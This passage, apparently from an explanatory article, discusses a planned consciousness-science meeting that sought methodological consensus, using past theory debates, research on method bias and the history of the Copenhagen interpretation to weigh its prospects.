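The most unusual part of the plan was collaborative work "towards a methodological and conceptual consensus", for which the organisers took inspiration from the Copenhagen interpretation of quantum mechanics. Wiese's *Call for Registration* (2026), sent to a philosophy mailing list, described the method as "bottom-up transdisciplinary moderation" and called it an experiment that would make history if it succeeded.

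"Bottom-up" implies that the proposals would come from participants rather than a committee, with moderators helping people from different disciplines understand one another. The organisers did not specify in the announcements which methods or concepts needed agreement, whether there would be a vote or a joint text, or how much dissent would still count as consensus. They also had not published a way to tell whether the experiment had worked.

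In earlier years, participants had also chosen their own questions, but a session could end in disagreement without failing. The Association for Mathematical Consciousness Science had said that the Sapporo discussions should help develop a shared sense of purpose and long-term goals, an aim that goes back to its constitution. People can share a purpose while disagreeing about almost everything else. Agreeing on concepts and methods is harder, and in 2019 Kleiner had wanted to make progress without first settling such disputes.

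In 2022, proponents of five leading theories, including IIT and the global workspace theory, debated in public at the annual meeting of the Association for the Scientific Study of Consciousness. They described what each theory was meant to explain, the mechanism it proposed, and what evidence could refute it. Mudrik (2025) concluded that there was more controversy than agreement, even on the most basic questions. In 2023, more than 100 researchers signed an open letter calling IIT pseudoscience, and others objected strongly to the label.

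The choice of methods is part of the trouble. Itay Yaron and colleagues examined 412 experiments on four theories and reported in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2022 that they could predict which theory an experiment would support from its methods alone. For example, experimenters often ask volunteers to report what they see. Reporting involves the front of the brain, so this design tends to favour theories that place consciousness there, while designs without a report tend to favour theories that place it further back. A common standard would make results easier to compare, but it could also partly decide which theory wins, so supporters of the losing theory would have good reason to refuse it.

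The Copenhagen interpretation of quantum mechanics is a less encouraging model than it sounds. No conference ever adopted it, and its main authors, Niels Bohr and Werner Heisenberg, disagreed on important points. Heisenberg popularised the name only in the 1950s. In a 2025 *Nature* survey of more than 1,100 physicists, 36 per cent favoured the interpretation. Penrose is among those who disagree with it.

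Physicists could tolerate this because they agreed on how to calculate the result of an experiment, whatever they thought the calculation meant. Consciousness researchers have no such shared method, and IIT and the Blums' model can lead to opposite conclusions about whether the same computer is conscious. Researchers in Copenhagen could still have agreed on vocabulary and on how to report experiments, which would probably have been more useful than a joint statement about what consciousness is.
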